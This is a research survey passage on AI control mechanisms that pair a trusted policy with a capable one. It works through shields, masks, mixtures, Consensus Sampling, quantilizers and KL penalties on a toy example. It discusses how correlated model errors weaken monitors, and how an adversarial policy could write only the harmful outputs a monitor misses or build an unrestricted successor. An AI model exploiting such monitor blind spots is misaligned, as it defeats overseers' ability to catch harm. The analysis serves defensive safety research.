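Cohen, Hutter and Nanda rank the models by how well they fit the record. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%.

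A smaller α makes the guarantee more reliable but keeps more models in the set, so they disagree more often. The theory gives only a very weak limit on the resulting interruptions. For n possible actions, the expected sum over all time of the cube of the chance of asking is at most

n α^−3 (24/w + 12).

The chance of asking must therefore fall towards zero. But with two actions and the values above, the bound still allows about 5 × 10^34 steps on which the chance exceeds 10%. The researchers wrote in a forum post about the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, that they thought their bounds could be much tighter.

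A small simulation was far more encouraging. The imitator learned to choose restaurants on behalf of a travel agent with three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the agent, with α set to 10^−14. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client needed a recommendation on only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

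That simulation included the true model by design. A real person's behaviour is unlikely to match any model exactly, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda leave approximate matches to later work.

### Attempts to approximate the remedy

Nobody has a practical way to compute the full set of plausible models for a system as complex as a language model. A common substitute is a finite ensemble, meaning several models trained separately. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses one to represent uncertainty about how an environment works. An ensemble of models of people could also supply the lowest probability, but if every member wrongly assigns a harmful action a 1% probability, the lowest value is still 1%. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on ensembles where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers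 all the important alternatives.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of set in a guardrail. The set contains plausible theories of the world, and the guardrail rejects an action if any of them puts its chance of harm above a limit. They tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions, where a reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the theories.

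This test had only 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough to calculate the set of plausible theories exactly. Even there, pessimism had no clear advantage over averaging, and its performance depended heavily on α. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating their weights.

### The limit on superhuman work

Keeping a capable policy close to human behavior also limits what it can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level, but not the best that a superhuman system could reach. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can often judge a result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never have tried the steps towards it.

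A third reader suggested applying the penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the output, as well as each token, would have to look normal. A conversation in which the teacher says nothing would look strange in summary even though most of its tokens incur little penalty. The reader based this idea on an analogy with work on image classifiers and said it would need testing.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the KL constraint and returns to a hard switch. The agent maximises reward most of the time, but hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted reward falls too low. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, so after a long run of good rewards it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

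With L at 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower the predicted value to −1, the point at which the mentor takes over. The agent can't rule out such a loss after a simple event that has never happened before, so the same open-mindedness that weakened the KL constraint triggers the switch to the mentor here.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the optimising policy never triggers a given simple event before a mentor does. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, while handing over control less and less often. But each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L that the first guarantee requires, and a larger L makes the agent more cautious.

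The agent is impossible to compute exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen ran no experiments. The switch responds to harmless new events as well as dangerous ones, so it can block achievements beyond the mentors' ability. The agent might also build a successor without the same restriction, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

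## One example put through every mechanism

The evidence so far on each mechanism comes from different tasks, models and measures of harm, which makes the results hard to compare. In the invented example below, every mechanism combines the same two policies, and there are only four possible outputs.

| Output | Value | Trusted policy | Capable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: excellent | 1 | 10% | 80% |
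| B: plain but sound | 0.5 | 80% | 10% |
| C: harmful, but looks excellent | 0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| D: an error typical of the trusted policy | 0 | 9.9% | 1% |

C might be a program that passes every test but has a hidden security hole, and D a program that doesn't run. On its own, the trusted policy has an average value of 0.10 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.50 and produces C 0.1% of the time. The capable policy averages 0.85 and produces C 9% of the time.

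### Working through a shield and a geometric mixture

Suppose a shield's monitor rejects 90% of C and 5% of everything else, and the shield replaces each rejected output with a fresh one from the trusted policy. The monitor correctly rejects 8.1% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 4.55%, so 12.65% of final outputs come from the trusted policy.

P(A) = 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.1265 × 0.10 = 0.773

P(B) = 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.1265 × 0.80 = 0.196

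P(C) = 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.1265 × 0.001 = 0.009

The average value is 0.773 + 0.5 × 0.196, or 0.87. This is slightly above the capable policy's own 0.85, because most interventions replace a worthless C with something that is usually a B.

An equal geometric mixture multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each output and takes the square root. For A this is √(0.10 × 0.80) = 0.283. B also gets 0.283, C gets 0.0095 and D gets 0.031. Dividing each by their sum, 0.607, gives probabilities of 47%, 47%, 1.6% and 5.2%. The average value is 0.70.

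### Results with a sound trusted policy

The other mechanisms follow from the formulas in their own sections.

| Mechanism | Setting | Average value | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| Capable policy alone | | 0.85 | 9% |
| Shield | Catches 90% of C, 5% false alarms | 0.87 | 0.9% |
| Mask | Allows outputs with a trusted probability of at least 5% | 0.93 | 0% |
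| Trusted editor | Turns 70% of C and 20% of A into B | 0.80 | 2.7% |
| Linear mixture | Equal weights | 0.675 | 4.6% |
| Geometric mixture | Equal weights | 0.70 | 1.6% |
| Consensus Sampling | One safe model of two, three attempts | 0.71 when it answers | 0.47% when it answers |
| Quantilizer | Top half, with C ranked first | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| KL penalty | β = 0.2, proxy rewards 1, 0.5, 1 and 0 | 0.79 | 0.6% |

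The mask does best because the trusted policy happens to give C a probability far below the 5% threshold and every other output a probability above it.

Consensus Sampling abstains 49% of the time. If the trusted policy answers in those cases, the average value over all requests is 0.61 and the chance of C is 0.29%.

Several mechanisms also bring in the trusted policy's ordinary mistakes. The capable policy produces D 1% of the time, but the shield raises this to 2.2% and the linear mixture to 5.5%.

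The quantilizer and the KL penalty use a score instead of the capable policy's probabilities. C and A have the same proxy reward, so under the KL penalty C stays exactly 1% as likely as A. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets applying the KL penalty as updating a belief, with the trusted policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Here only the prior keeps C rare, and a misleading reward can outweigh it. If C's proxy reward is 2 instead of 1, the chance of C rises from 0.6% to 47% and the average value falls to 0.42.

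### Results with a flawed trusted policy

Now suppose the trusted policy shares the fault, perhaps because both models learned from the same insecure code. It produces C 6% of the time and B 74.1% of the time, with A and D unchanged. As a result, the editor now catches only 10% of C. The other settings stay the same, and C's proxy reward is 1.

| Mechanism | Chance of C before | Chance of C with the flaw | Average value with the flaw |
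|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy alone | 0.1% | 6% | 0.47 |
| Capable policy alone | 9% | 9% | 0.85 |
| Shield | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.87 |
| Mask | 0% | 9% | 0.85 |
| Trusted editor | 2.7% | 8.1% | 0.77 |
| Linear mixture | 4.6% | 7.5% | 0.66 |
| Geometric mixture | 1.6% | 11% | 0.63 |
| Consensus Sampling, when it answers | 0.47% | 22% | 0.56 |
| Quantilizer | 0.2% | 12% | 0.54 |
| KL penalty | 0.6% | 27% | 0.59 |

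The mask goes from blocking every C to blocking none, because the trusted policy now assigns C a probability above the threshold. The linear mixture is halfway between the two policies. The last four mechanisms in the table produce C more often than either policy does alone.

For the quantilizer and the KL penalty, this happens because C scores well. The quantilizer doubles C's trusted probability, the most its cap allows. Under the KL penalty, C is now 60% as likely as A, so it gains almost as much from training as A does. If C's proxy reward were 2, C would make up 98% of outputs.

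### How agreement amplifies a shared fault

The geometric mixture and Consensus Sampling use no score, but they favour outputs on which the two policies agree. With one safe model out of two, Consensus Sampling keeps the smaller of the two probabilities for each output. With the flaw, the smaller probabilities are 10% for A, 10% for B, 6% for C and 1% for D, which total 27%. When the method answers, it returns C with probability 6/27, or 22%.

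The policies disagree strongly about A and B, so those outputs lose most of their probability. The policies nearly agree about C, so it keeps most of its probability, and rescaling the total to 100% then makes C much more likely.

Under Consensus Sampling, an answer is more likely to contain the fault than either policy's own output if

smaller probability of the fault / larger probability of the fault > Z,

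where Z is the overlap between the two policies. With the flaw, the left side is 6/9, or 0.67, and Z is 0.27. Before the flaw, the left side was only 0.011 and Z was 0.21. In other words, the method amplifies a fault when the policies agree more closely about the fault than about outputs in general. In this example, that happens once the trusted policy's chance of C exceeds about 2.1%. The geometric mixture passes the capable policy's 9% at about 3.8%.

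The guarantees still hold. The example exactly reaches the limit of 1/Z that Vyas and colleagues prove, since 6% divided by 0.27 is 22%. Consensus Sampling abstains 39% of the time with the flaw, so C reaches the user in about 14% of all requests, below the method's cap of 18% (3 × 6%). The caps are less useful when the trusted policy's own risk is high.

A linear mixture can't amplify a fault in this way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the mixture's probability for an outcome depends only on the probabilities the two sources give that outcome. The mixture's probability always lies between those two values.

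The probability that a geometric mixture gives C also depends on the policies' probabilities for the other outputs. If C and "not C" were the only two outputs, mixing 6% and 9% equally would give 7.4%, which is between them. The mixture gives C 11% only because "not C" covers three outputs, and the two policies divide the remaining probability among them differently.

Linear mixing still isn't the better choice in general, since it lets through far more C when only the capable policy has the fault. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right way to combine two probabilities depends on how the sources are related. Averaging is correct when exactly one of two cases applies and each source describes one of them. Multiplying the odds is correct when the sources share a prior and have independent evidence, but it can count the same evidence twice when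 they don't.

Language models often share faults. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A check based on agreement cannot flag an error that all the models share.

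Kalai and his co-authors expect Consensus Sampling to work better against backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, than against jailbreaks. When the method relies on one of two models being safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both. A universal jailbreak often works on many models, so it can cause the same fault in both without anyone tampering with them.

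### Why the shield appears to resist the flaw

The shield's chance of C rises only from 0.9% to 1.7%. Of that 1.7%, 0.9 percentage points come from harmful outputs the monitor missed, and the rest comes from the flawed fallback. The shield that Krasowski and colleagues define would also prevent the fallback's share, because its replacement actions must pass verification too.

The good result depends on the monitor still catching 90% of C when the trusted policy has learned to produce it. That assumption is reasonable if the monitor is a physical calculation or a separate test. If the monitor is the trusted model itself, or a closely related model, it may share the flaw. If it caught only 10% of C, as the flawed editor does, the shield's chance of C would rise to 8.4%.

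*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested how well language models judge which of two responses is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful outputs in general, and the same factor applies to harmful outputs from the capable policy it monitors. It would then miss 77% of that policy's harmful outputs, and the shield's chance of C would be about 7.3%. Judging responses is a different task from monitoring for harm, so this is only a rough indication of how much independence matters.

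A weaker monitor's errors may be more independent. In the same study, the average correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one was 0.07, compared with 0.56 among the three frontier models. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time, so they would miss many harmful outputs through their own errors.

Using a model from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies. When one model graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. A monitor that compares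 an output with its own answer would do the same.

### How much the rankings depend on the numbers

Small changes to the settings alter the ranking in the first results table. If the trusted policy's probability for A drops from 10% to 4% and the difference goes to B, the mask removes A. The mask's average value then falls from 0.93 to 0.45, slightly below that of the trusted policy alone.

The quantilizer does poorly in that table mainly because it chooses from the top half of the trusted policy's outputs. A quantilizer that chose from the top tenth would reach an average value of 0.99, the highest of any mechanism here, with a 1% chance of C. But with the flawed trusted policy, the same quantilizer would produce C 60% of the time. Halving the KL penalty's β to 0.1 gives an average value of 0.97, which is higher than the shield's, and a 0.9% chance of C, which is roughly the same as the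 shield's.

The rankings also depend on how bad C is. The average values treat it as worthless, like a program that doesn't run, but not harmful. If each C subtracted 5 points instead, the capable policy's average would fall to 0.40 and the linear mixture's to 0.45, while the trusted policy alone would stay at about 0.50. The capable policy is worse than the trusted one when the damage from a harmful output is more than about four times the benefit of an excellent one.

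### Sequences, learning and adaptation

The example covers a single decision, but the risk of C and the soft methods' divergence both add up over many. With the shield, the chance of at least one C in 100 independent decisions like this one would be about 60%, compared with about 10% for the trusted policy alone. The equal geometric mixture diverges from the trusted policy by 0.48 nats per decision, so it would use up a total budget of 20 nats after about 42 decisions. The adjustable weight that He and colleagues use would stay within the budget, but the example fixes the weight in advance.

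The capable policy in the example also never learns from the constraint. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse how learning agents respond when a supervisor changes their actions before they take effect. Some common learning algorithms ignore the changes, while others learn to avoid those that reduce their reward, sometimes with considerable effort. Two initially identical capable policies could therefore respond very differently to the same shield if they learn with different algorithms.

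A capable policy that is trying to cause harm can do much more damage than the tables show. Suppose it puts all its probability on C, while the trusted policy is sound and produces C 0.1% of the time. The linear mixture then produces C 50% of the time, and the editor lets C through 30% of the time. The geometric mixture produces C every time, because C is the only output that both policies give any probability. An adjustable weight with a budget would prevent this, since making C certain takes 6.9 nats.

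The ratio caps work much better. Consensus Sampling returns C in only 0.3% of requests and abstains in the rest, and the quantilizer's rate of returning C stays at 0.2%. The mask still blocks C, but it needs a fallback because the capable policy gives no probability to any allowed output.

The shield would produce C about 10% of the time, provided the capable policy can't identify which harmful outputs the monitor misses. If it can, it will write only those, and all of them will get through.
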